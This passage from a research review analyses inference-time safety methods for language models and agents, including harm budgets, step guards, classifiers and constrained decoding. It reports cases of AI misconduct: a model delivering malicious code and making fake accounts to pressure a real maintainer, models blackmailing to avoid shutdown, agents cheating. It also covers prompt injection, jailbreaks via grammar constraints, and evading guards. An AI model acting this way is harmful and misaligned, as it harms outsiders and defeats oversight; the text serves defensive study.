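Most searches have to find an answer that is useful as well as safe. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, proposed InferenceGuard, which gives each answer a fixed budget of harm. A cost model assigns a cost of zero or more to each new token. If z is the remaining budget and c the cost of the next token, the budget becomes

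(z − c)/γ,

where γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. With γ = 1, this is ordinary subtraction. Once the budget reaches zero, the search treats the answer as infinitely bad, whatever its reward.

Unlike a harm budget, a penalty lets reward compensate for harm. Suppose one answer has a reward of 20 and a harm score of 15, and another has a reward of 8 and a harm score of 4. If each unit of harm subtracts one unit of reward, the first answer totals 5 and the second totals 4, so the search selects the first. With a harm budget of 10, the search has to discard the first answer.

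"Almost surely safe" means that the probability of exceeding the budget is zero. Answers that exceed the budget are given infinite cost, so a rule with any positive chance of producing one has an infinite average cost. A rule that minimises average cost, and whose average cost is finite, therefore has zero probability of exceeding the budget. This guarantee assumes that some way of answering always stays within budget, that the search finds the optimal rule, and that the cost model correctly identifies what is harmful.

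The working algorithm only approximates the optimal rule. It samples many continuations of 32 tokens each, scores them and keeps the best quarter. When safety scores for unfinished answers aren't available, a small network trained on the model's internal states predicts whether an answer will end within the safety limit. If no continuation looks safe, the algorithm samples again and blocks the tokens that the failed attempts used at each position. Blocking these tokens makes the new attempts more varied, but also pushes the model towards text it would normally be less likely to write. If the last round fails too, the search continues with the candidates it has.

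Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF with a budget of 10. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training, 100% of answers stayed within budget, and the average reward for helpfulness was higher than with any competing method. With Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, 91.04% of answers stayed within budget. Nearly 9% exceeded it, although according to the theorem an optimal rule never would.

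Even the 100% is limited evidence of safety, because the same cost model guided the search and graded the results. If it wrongly gives a harmful answer a low cost, the search can select that answer and the evaluation will count it as safe. The test shows that the search can find answers that pass the cost model's check, but it doesn't measure how often that check is wrong.

A cost budget can also lead search to answers that use nearly all of it. Ji and colleagues report that the highest total costs were just under the limit, as their theory suggests. This is fine if the limit marks a real boundary between acceptable and harmful answers, but if the cost model is slightly too lenient there, search will tend to find the answers whose costs it underestimates. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

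### STAIR's safety-informed tree search

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, used safety scores in a tree search whose main purpose was to produce training data. The model writes its reasoning in steps and then gives an answer. It rates its own answer for helpfulness, H, and safety, S, both from −1 to 1. The reward is

R = S × H + 2S.

| Answer | S | H | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
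| Safe refusal of little help | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Harmful but useless | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful and detailed | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Since R = S × (H + 2) and H + 2 is always positive, every answer rated safe gets a higher reward than every answer rated unsafe. Among unsafe answers, more helpful ones get lower rewards, because a detailed answer to a dangerous request does more damage.

This ranking holds for finished answers but not necessarily for the steps leading to them, because tree search normally values a step by averaging the values of the answers that follow it. A step that always leads to a refusal is worth 1, while a step that leads to a safe, helpful answer 90% of the time and a harmful, detailed one 10% of the time is worth 2.4, so the search ranks it higher. A branch can end in serious harm almost a third of the time and still outrank a certain refusal.

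Zhang and colleagues paired better and worse steps from the search trees and trained the model to prefer the better ones. They repeated this three times, then used the same trees to train a separate scorer for partial answers. That scorer guides best-of-N or beam search when the model is in use.

The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.41 out of 1 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, against two strong jailbreak methods. Initial training on examples of step-by-step safety reasoning raised the score to 0.65, the three rounds of search-based training raised it to 0.88, and adding beam search with the new scorer raised it to 0.94. Training also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 85.6% to 87.6%, and the model's win rate against GPT-4 on general requests from 25.6% to 38.7%. Search at the time of use added more than three percentage points to that win rate.

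Unlike SAFFRON-1, STAIR provides evidence that search can improve safety and helpfulness together. But as in Liu and colleagues' tree search, the scorer and the proposer came from the same training, so the result is weak evidence about search with a scorer that rewards unsafe shortcuts.

### When none of the samples is safe

Filtering fails if the proposer generates no safe candidates. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found this problem in models that reason about images and text. Training for better reasoning had weakened the models' safety behaviour. On one jailbreak benchmark, attacks succeeded 19% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69% of the time against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it.

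The first method tried was to draw up to 20 versions of the next reasoning step and keep the safest. In all three models tested this way, even the safest version scored below the safety threshold. A rule that only chooses among a model's own samples can't help when all of them fall below the threshold.

Their method, SafeThink, changes the context instead. Llama Guard 3 scores the safety of each reasoning step from −1 to 1, and the system keeps the step if the score is at least 0. Otherwise, it discards the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and samples again. With this phrase, as few as two samples were enough to cross the threshold, while more neutral phrases such as "Wait, think again" did not work. The researchers looked for a phrase that made a safe next step likely and kept the KL divergence from the model's usual continuation small.

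SafeThink is a satisficing rule, so it leaves any acceptable step alone. Intervening in only the first one to three steps was usually enough, probably because the early steps set the plan and the later ones fill it in.

The table gives averages over several models. An attack counted as successful if any of three responses was harmful, so the test is slightly harder for models to pass than one that samples a single response.

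| Defence | Successful attacks | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Skip the reasoning | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Shorten the reasoning | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| Fixed safety phrase at the start | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

SafeThink added about 0.3 seconds to an average response of 7.6 seconds. GPT-4, rather than the check that guided the model, judged whether attacks had succeeded, which makes the result more convincing than InferenceGuard's 100%. However, the researchers picked the phrase using samples from the same four jailbreak benchmarks they tested on. The accuracy figures come from mathematical questions about images, so they give little indication of whether the model would refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

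### StepGuard

Checks matter more for agents, because a harmful command may be impossible to undo. StepGuard (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a four-billion-parameter model that examines each proposed tool call before it runs. Its input is the user's request, the available tools and everything the agent has done so far.

Step-level safety checks often make far more of one type of error than the other. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a guard called AgentDoG missed only 1% of unsafe actions but wrongly flagged 74% of safe ones. Another, TS-Guard, missed 25% of unsafe actions and wrongly flagged 6% of safe ones. A guard's verdicts also tended to be less stable on the kind of action, safe or unsafe, that it judged less accurately. A guard that misses many unsafe actions may therefore be especially vulnerable to repeated attempts.

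To get a better balance, the researchers generated pairs of action sequences that were identical up to a risky step, where the agent either took the unsafe action or refused or found a safe alternative. They also included harmless uses of the same tools so that the guard couldn't just learn to flag certain tools. They first trained the guard on about 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning, giving more weight to safe or unsafe actions depending on which the guard was currently judging less accurately.

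| Training | Safe cases flagged | Unsafe cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 30.7% | 8.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Fixed extra weight on safe cases | 14.6% | 22.5% |
| Adjustable weights (StepGuard) | 21.6% | 13.6% |

If StepGuard raised false alarms at 21.6% of harmless steps, it would interrupt 91% of harmless ten-step tasks. But on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which outside text contains instructions meant to redirect an agent, it reduced successful attacks by an average of 77.3% and lowered performance on harmless tasks by only 2.8 percentage points. The cases in the table must therefore be much harder to judge than the actions an agent ordinarily takes.

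On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time and the agent completed 90.7% of harmless tasks. On AgentDyn, the figures were 9.3% and 66.7%. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the adjustable weights raised task completion by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, but also raised the attack success rate by 0.3 points on each. That seems a good tradeoff for an agent that proposes one action at a time. With several candidates per step, a stricter guard might well be better, since the search could often use another candidate when the guard wrongly blocked one.

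On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, StepGuard lowered the score for harmful actions from 22.8 to 3.4. But it also reduced completion of harmless tasks by about a quarter, from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues found no guard with a clearly favourable balance between the two on this benchmark.

### Letting the agent revise its plan

Blocking an action protects the user from an attack but may also end a legitimate task. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a planted instruction to email out private files. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the summary.

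*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a system for such cases. Its guard, a nine-billion-parameter model, returns one of three decisions before each action. "Proceed" runs the action, and "refuse" ends the task with an explanation. "Update" gives the agent written feedback on what went wrong, and the agent produces a new plan for the guard to check. If the guard hasn't approved a plan after three checks, the task ends without running the action.

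The guard was trained on 5,288 agent histories, with explanations written by GPT-5.4. The table shows results on Agent Security Bench, averaged over four agents and two kinds of planted instruction.

| Guard in TRIAD | Successful attacks | User's task completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Same model without the special training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| Trained guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

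The untrained guard stopped more attacks, but mostly by making the agent give up, so the agent completed no more of users' work than it did without a guard. Training the guard to ask for revisions more than doubled task completion but also nearly doubled the number of successful attacks. The better choice depends on how much damage an attack can do.

Part of the increase could come from the revisions themselves, although Sun and colleagues attribute it to a less conservative guard. If an agent proposes three unsafe plans and the guard has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 27% of the time. The agent also learns from the feedback what the guard objected to, and an agent intent on harm could use this to disguise its plan instead of correcting it. None of these experiments tested an agent that was trying to get past its guard.

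Sun and colleagues also used AgentHarm to measure how often TRIAD refused harmless tasks. In the table, a higher harm score means the agent completed more of a harmful request.

| Agent | Harm score, no guard | Harm score, TRIAD | Harmless tasks refused, no guard | Harmless tasks refused, TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.0 | 9.9 | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.9 | 13.3 | 1.1% | 19.3% |
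| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7 | 15.4 | 0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 4.0% | 13.6% |

TRIAD helped most with agents that were unsafe to begin with. GPT-5.1 already refused most harmful requests, and it scored slightly worse with TRIAD than without it on the researchers' combined measure of helpfulness and safety. The harmless tasks in the test resemble harmful ones, so the results probably overstate how often agents would refuse needlessly in ordinary work. On 51 everyday tasks with no attack, the agent performed almost as well with the trained guard as without it.

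With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the average time per step rose from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, which adds more than four minutes to a 50-step task. The slowest step took 27.5 seconds. Long revision loops were rare, since 93% of update requests led to a final decision at the next check.

The StepGuard and TRIAD experiments checked one proposed action at a time, with no scorer choosing among alternatives. They show how well guards work on an agent's usual proposals, including those it makes under attack, but not what happens when a search looks for the highest-scoring action the guard will allow. That difference mattered in the robot study, where a safety filter let through more unsafe actions with 75 candidates than with five.

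### What deployed classifiers cost

Anthropic designed classifiers to run alongside its public models and screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower task than recognising any unsafe action. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service.

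In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that needs less compute. They began with a classifier that reads each response together with the request, which used about 50% more compute than the earlier design. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, about 10% of traffic. Its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal, so the system can tolerate many false alarms. The small classifier needs about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, but it accounts for roughly 77% of the total because it reads all the traffic. Together with more efficient models and software, this arrangement reduced compute by a factor of 5.4.

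The final system replaces the first classifier with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes while writing, so the first check adds almost no computation. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's output over consecutive tokens so that one odd token wouldn't mark a whole response as harmful. The complete system uses less than a fortieth of the computation of the single large classifier. If the 23.7% from 2025 is a fair starting point, the added computation is around 1%.

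When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If each step of a 50-step task were flagged at the same rate, and any flag stopped the task, the check would interrupt about 2.5% of tasks. At 0.38% per step, it would interrupt 17%. An agent's actions may trigger a check more or less often than chat messages do.

Probes that need little compute could be particularly useful in a search. If a system checks each candidate once, the checks take the same fraction of total compute however many candidates there are. The extra compute that Qiu and colleagues found comes from running a separate scorer on every branch at every step. A probe avoids most of this because it reuses computation the proposer has already done. But using less compute doesn't reduce the number of unsafe candidates a check misses, and in a two-stage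 system, candidates the probe misses never reach the more accurate classifier.

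## Does restricting what a model can write preserve its trained behaviour?

A safety check can miss a harmful candidate, so a designer can also restrict the proposer to certain words, formats or tools. The proposer then can't write the excluded outputs, however many candidates the search draws, but the restriction also makes every output it still allows more likely.

### Constrained decoding

*Constrained decoding* enforces a restriction one token at a time. A parser tracks the text's position in a set of grammar rules and lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid output. The system sets the proposer's probability for every other token to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities by dividing each by their total. Likelihood cut-offs such as top-p rescale in the same way, but they remove unlikely tokens rather than invalid ones.

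*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that the method works with ordinary sampling, beam search or always taking the most likely token. The method used to be slow, but *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports nearly the speed of unrestricted generation, after some preparation for each grammar.

Most restrictions in commercial use are *schemas*, which list the fields an output must contain and the values each can take. The output is usually JSON, a text format of labelled fields that other programs can read. For agents, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a strict mode that guarantees that tool names and inputs match a schema.

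A guarantee of this kind can rule out some behaviour completely. If the coding agent from earlier can write only to the source folder, it can't edit the tests, however many candidates the search draws. But it can still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Likewise, an agent whose only tool sends email to approved addresses can still send a confidential file to one of them. Preventing that requires checking the message's content.

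Rescaling can also make the remaining bad behaviour more common. Suppose an agent that is unsure how to proceed asks the user 60% of the time, reads a log 39% of the time and deletes a file 1% of the time. If the list of permitted actions leaves out asking the user, the deletion rate rises to 2.5%, because the other two actions made up only 40% of the original probability. Best-of-10 could then delete the file at most 22% of the time, up from at most 9.6% without the restriction. The restriction and best-of-N together can make a permitted action up to N/A times as likely, where A is the original probability of all permitted actions combined (0.4 here), so a designer has to measure the rate of bad behaviour with the restriction in place.

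### Where the doubt goes

Suppose a model answers a question with "unsure" 70% of the time, "yes" 20% and "no" 10%. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model answers "yes" 67% of the time and "no" 33%. "Yes" is still twice as likely as "no", but the model can no longer express the doubt it was trained to express.

Drawing more samples makes the answer look more certain. A majority vote over 100 formatted answers returns "yes" more than 99.9% of the time, although only a fifth of the unrestricted model's answers are "yes". Without the restriction, the same vote would almost always return "unsure".

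*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) found a similar loss in practice. Thirteen models read social media posts that came with counts of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people had reacted. The honest answer was that there was no evidence. Each model answered in prose, in JSON with an option to report insufficient evidence, and in JSON where every field required a definite answer. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of responses that invented a reaction.

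| Model | Prose | JSON, can abstain | JSON, cannot abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a format removing a trained behaviour. Haiku, by contrast, has a zero in the last column because it broke the format all 40 times to explain in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. They could do this because the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it. Constrained decoding would have made those explanations impossible.

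Usman enforced the format on five open models, and they invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials. The format allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value, but in 203 trials none of the five used it in any of the three fields that described the reaction. This is limited evidence of lost training, because the models had rarely abstained in prose either. Four of them had invented reactions in at least 92% of their prose answers, and the fifth in 82%.

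Whether the model invented an answer also depended on the type of field. When GPT-5.5 filled in forms about support calls with no transcript, it invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because that field accepted only a fixed list of moods. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted any text and the model could write that no quote was available.

### Leaving room to refuse

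Format constraints can remove refusals, just as they can remove doubt. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (June 2026), Zhang, Lu and Li found that such constraints can defeat safety training.

Designers therefore need to keep refusal and abstention as possible outputs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, a model can still refuse an unsafe request when a schema is in force, and the API returns the refusal as a separate value that the developer's program can detect. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, found that adding an explicit refusal option to forced-choice tasks greatly reduced unsafe answers from several high-capability models, often to near zero, although the effect varied between models.

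In a search, the scorer also has to give an honest abstention a good score. Suppose a model abstains 98% of the time and invents an answer the other 2%, and the scorer prefers any completed field to an abstention. Best-of-10 then returns an invented answer 18% of the time, and best-of-100 87% of the time.

### Why masking differs from conditioning

Removing invalid tokens one at a time does not give the same distribution as conditioning the whole answer on being valid. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, 17 strings in total. These are equally likely under the model, so conditioning on validity gives each a probability of 1/17.

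With token-by-token masking, the grammar allows either digit at the start, so half of all outputs start with 0. After a 0, the grammar allows only four more zeros, so masking returns 00000 half the time. This string had a probability of 1/32 under the model, so masking makes it 16 times as likely, compared with about 1.9 times for conditioning. This happens because masking chooses the first digit without accounting for how many continuations will be invalid.

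The exact correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without restrictions after that token, would finish with a valid output. In the example, this chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which restores the right odds of 1 to 16. This chance is also what the ideal process verifier from the discussion of tree search would compute if validity were the final score. Calculating it exactly is impractical for real grammars.

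Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, estimates the correction. They draw 1,000 unrestricted samples for each grammar, record which are valid, and train a small predictor on the parser's internal state and the candidate token. They tested it with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for logical formulas. The comparison includes ASAp, which learns from invalid attempts as it samples. The divergences are averages over all the grammars.

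| Method | KL divergence from the conditioned model | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| ASAp, up to 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.6 |
| SHIM, simplest full version | 0.04 | 2.5 |

SHIM was probably faster than masking because it avoided choices that led to long forced endings. ASAp would get closer to the target with more samples, but on one database-query grammar it needed about 84 minutes for a single output. SHIM did less well on database queries than on logical formulas, and plain masking was best on one of the four queries tested. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the grammar already in force. That training changes the proposer, so a designer would need to measure its dispositions again.

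These experiments measured how well each method preserved the model's relative preferences among valid outputs, which is close to what a selection rule is meant to preserve. But no correction of this kind can restore an answer that the format forbids. In the yes/no example, masking and exact conditioning both give 67% and 33%.

The simplest way to condition exactly on validity is to draw complete answers until one is valid, as a satisficing rule would. This is slow when few answers are valid, but the discarded answers show what the format excludes. If 70% of all the answers drawn were "unsure", a designer would have good reason to change the format.

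### Asking for a format

Asking for JSON can change a model's behaviour even when nothing enforces the format. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked 44 models to choose one answer from many equally good ones, such as the name of a tree. When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 41% of the time in ordinary chat and 64% of the time in JSON.

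Parikh also identified 144 cases in which a model regularly gave an answer that most other models did not. Asking for JSON significantly changed the distribution of answers in 53% of these cases. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in chat, but named it every time in JSON. Enforcing the schema added almost nothing to the overall effect.

These preferences are harmless, and the study did not measure safety-trained behaviour. But they are trained dispositions, and if changing the output format can move a preference from 0% to 100%, the rate of misbehaviour measured in chat may poorly predict the rate in an agent that answers in JSON.

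### Safety trigger tokens

A restriction can also push a model towards a trained behaviour. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a model that starts to refuse usually goes on refusing. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, use this to defend against jailbreaks. They collect a model's refusals of harmful requests and record how often each token comes first. They then draw the first token of every response from that distribution and let the model write the rest normally.

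Across the eight models examined, which included GPT-5.1, 86% to 100% of refusals began with the token "I". Since "I" can also begin a helpful answer, forcing a model to start with it does not force a refusal.

The table compares three models with and without the method. The attack figures are averages over eight kinds of jailbreak. The refusal figures come from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

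| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless questions refused | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.0% → 1.0% | 41.2% → 42.4% | 14.0% → 12.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 78.5% → 8.0% | 34.0% → 36.0% | 16.5% → 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% → 15.0% | 2.0% → 4.0% | 72.0% → 63.4% |

On Llama 2, the method added 2% to the time per token. A program counted an attack as a failure if the response contained a standard refusal phrase, so it could miss responses that began with a refusal and then complied. Two people therefore checked 50 supposedly harmless responses from each model and found no harmful continuations.

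Gu and colleagues describe the loss on coding as extremely marginal. That is hard to accept for Qwen, which lost 8.5 percentage points even after they had removed the introductory sentences that the forced token produced. On school mathematics, accuracy fell only for Vicuna, by 1.5 points. A fourth model, Gemma 2 9B, refused 20.8% of the harmless questions with the method and 12.0% without it, a much larger increase than in the other three. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) likewise found that needless refusals depend on the combination of defence and model, so a designer can't rely on results from another model.

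Forcing a response to start with "I" conflicts with strict formats such as JSON. It also departs far from the model's own probabilities on the prompts where the method matters most. If a jailbreak has reduced the chance of opening with "I" to 1%, forcing that token makes such openings 100 times as likely. The method overrides what the model would do under attack to preserve the refusals that training produced on ordinary harmful requests.

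### Speculative safety-aware decoding

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) use a small model to guide a large one throughout the response. They train the small model to stop and refuse even after a harmful response has begun. It drafts a few tokens at a time, and the large model evaluates them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one.

The system tracks how many of the drafted tokens it accepts. On harmless requests the two models tend to agree, so a low acceptance rate suggests that the large model is complying with something the small one would refuse. While agreement is high, the system mostly chooses among tokens that both models rank highly. When agreement drops, it also allows tokens that only one of them ranks highly. It scores each token by

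P_large + α × (P_small − P_large),

where α is 0.3 in the first mode and 0.8 in the second for the Llama 2 models. Suppose the large model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.1% and the small model gives it 90%. In the second mode, the token's score is about 0.72 before rescaling, so the system will probably choose it. In the first mode, it would usually be excluded for not being among the large model's top tokens.

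In the main test, each response already contained 20 tokens of harmful text, and the model had to continue it.

| Large model | Harmful responses | School mathematics score | Time per token, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% → 5.8% | 15.9 → 13.7 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% → 5.5% | 32.3 → 26.5 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% → 10.3% | 24.6 → 22.4 | 0.92 |

The method saves time, which is unusual for a safety measure. On XSTest, Llama 2 7B refused 20.8% of harmless questions with the method and 20.0% without it, according to a judging model. Retraining the large model directly for the same kind of safety raised needless refusals to 29.6%. The main drawback was in mathematics, where the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell by nearly a fifth. The small model had only 1.1 billion parameters and was bad at mathematics, so its influence probably made the reasoning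 worse.

The method switches to the safer mode only when the two models disagree, so it offers little protection against a request that gets past both. Even the large models in the table are old and small. The researchers tested this method and the safety trigger token on single responses, not in a search.

### The cost in reasoning accuracy

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they must answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Six open models averaged 61.5% on mathematics, science and logic problems when they answered freely. Asking for a format lowered this to 57.3%, and enforcing it by masking lowered it further to 55.7%. Most of the loss therefore came from the request, so better masking could recover only a small part of it.

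Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average when they were only asked to use a format. But when the decoder enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 percentage points because it filled the answer field with placeholders and skipped the calculation. Enforcing JSON did not cause a similar drop, probably because the model's training had concentrated on JSON.

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much a restriction reduces performance depends on how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability. The table shows accuracy on 100 hard mathematics problems.

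| Model | Free reasoning | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Stronger models can lose accuracy too. On AIME competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it answered in JSON, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

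The two studies appear to disagree about Haiku 4.5, which lost no accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests. This is probably because Fan's format was much more demanding. It required separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach and verified steps, and many of Haiku's answers ran out of space before they were finished. Haiku was nearly as accurate as Sonnet when reasoning freely, so accuracy in prose doesn't reliably predict how well a model will perform in a required format.

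The most restrictive format reduced accuracy the most. When Fan required GPT-4o-mini to answer through a tool call, the model wrote almost no reasoning and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. An agent restricted to permitted tool calls may therefore need a place to write out its reasoning before it acts.

Letting the model answer freely and then reformat the answer recovers most of the loss. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with answering directly in the required format, and significantly reduced it in two. A free-form answer also lets the model express uncertainty, although the final format still needs a place to record it. Reformatting every answer roughly doubles the tokens used, but a search can score the free-form candidates and reformat only the one it selects.

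## When does search change behaviour even though every candidate is likely?

Caps on the number of candidates, quantilizers and divergence penalties all rely on the assumption that a system will behave about as well as the proposer if it stays close to the proposer's distribution. These methods can fail if the proposer misbehaves, if harmless steps add up to a harmful plan, if search leads the proposer into situations where it acts differently, or if developers train on the outputs that search selected. In these cases, each candidate may be likely under the proposer's distribution, so a rule against unlikely outputs would exclude few of them.

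### A proposer that misbehaves

Suppose an agent cheats in 60% of its attempts at some task. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 limits cheating to ten times that rate, which allows the agent to cheat every time. Even under the most cautious setting of these selection rules, which is to take a single ordinary sample, the agent cheats 60% of the time.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no part in the test. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.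 AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges of the same kind. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the highest average chance this implies for a batch of ten runs.

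| Model | One run | At least one of ten runs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 98% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 52% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 3% |

For an agent with real internet access, the last column matters even if the scorer is perfect, because all ten runs have already acted by the time anyone compares them.

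Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, as did that of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The other models' reasoning mostly cited harm or the attack being outside the task. Search is good at getting past practical obstacles, so I expect it to produce delivery attempts from GPT-5.5 more readily than from a model that stopped because of those other objections.

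The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but its successors did so much more often, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

### Does safety training carry over?

Developers could try to fix the proposer before turning to the selection rule, but how far they can do so depends on whether safety training carries over to situations it didn't cover. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

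*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers seven months earlier, reports more encouraging results. It tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with carefully written responses, cut misbehaviour to about 1%. Training on just 3 million tokens of ordinary chat, in which the model advised users on ethical problems, worked equally well. It also improved behaviour on a broader automated assessment, while training on the similar dilemmas didn't improve results on separate audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

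*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives further evidence of wide carry-over. In that study, AI agents devised training fixes for ten known failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

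These findings are compatible with Lindsey's judgement, because the outcome depends heavily on the training data. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. Mythos 5 also came out in June 2026, after Anthropic had adopted many of the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. Those methods did not prevent the behaviour in AISI's test, whatever they achieved on fictional dilemmas.

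A candidate cap can be set too high if it relies on a low failure rate measured on cases that resemble the model's training. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. Kutasov and colleagues still found that it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A cap based on its blackmail rate would have been much too high.

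### Selection rules for a bad proposer

Some of the earlier advice reverses when the proposer often misbehaves. If 60% of proposed actions are bad but the scorer reliably marks them down, ten candidates are much safer than one, since all ten are bad only 0.6% of the time. A tight cap on candidates would then mostly prevent search from correcting the proposer. Search can make this correction only if it scores the actions before running any of them and at least one candidate is good.

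Output restrictions help whether or not the proposer is well trained. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of the incident and no longer is.

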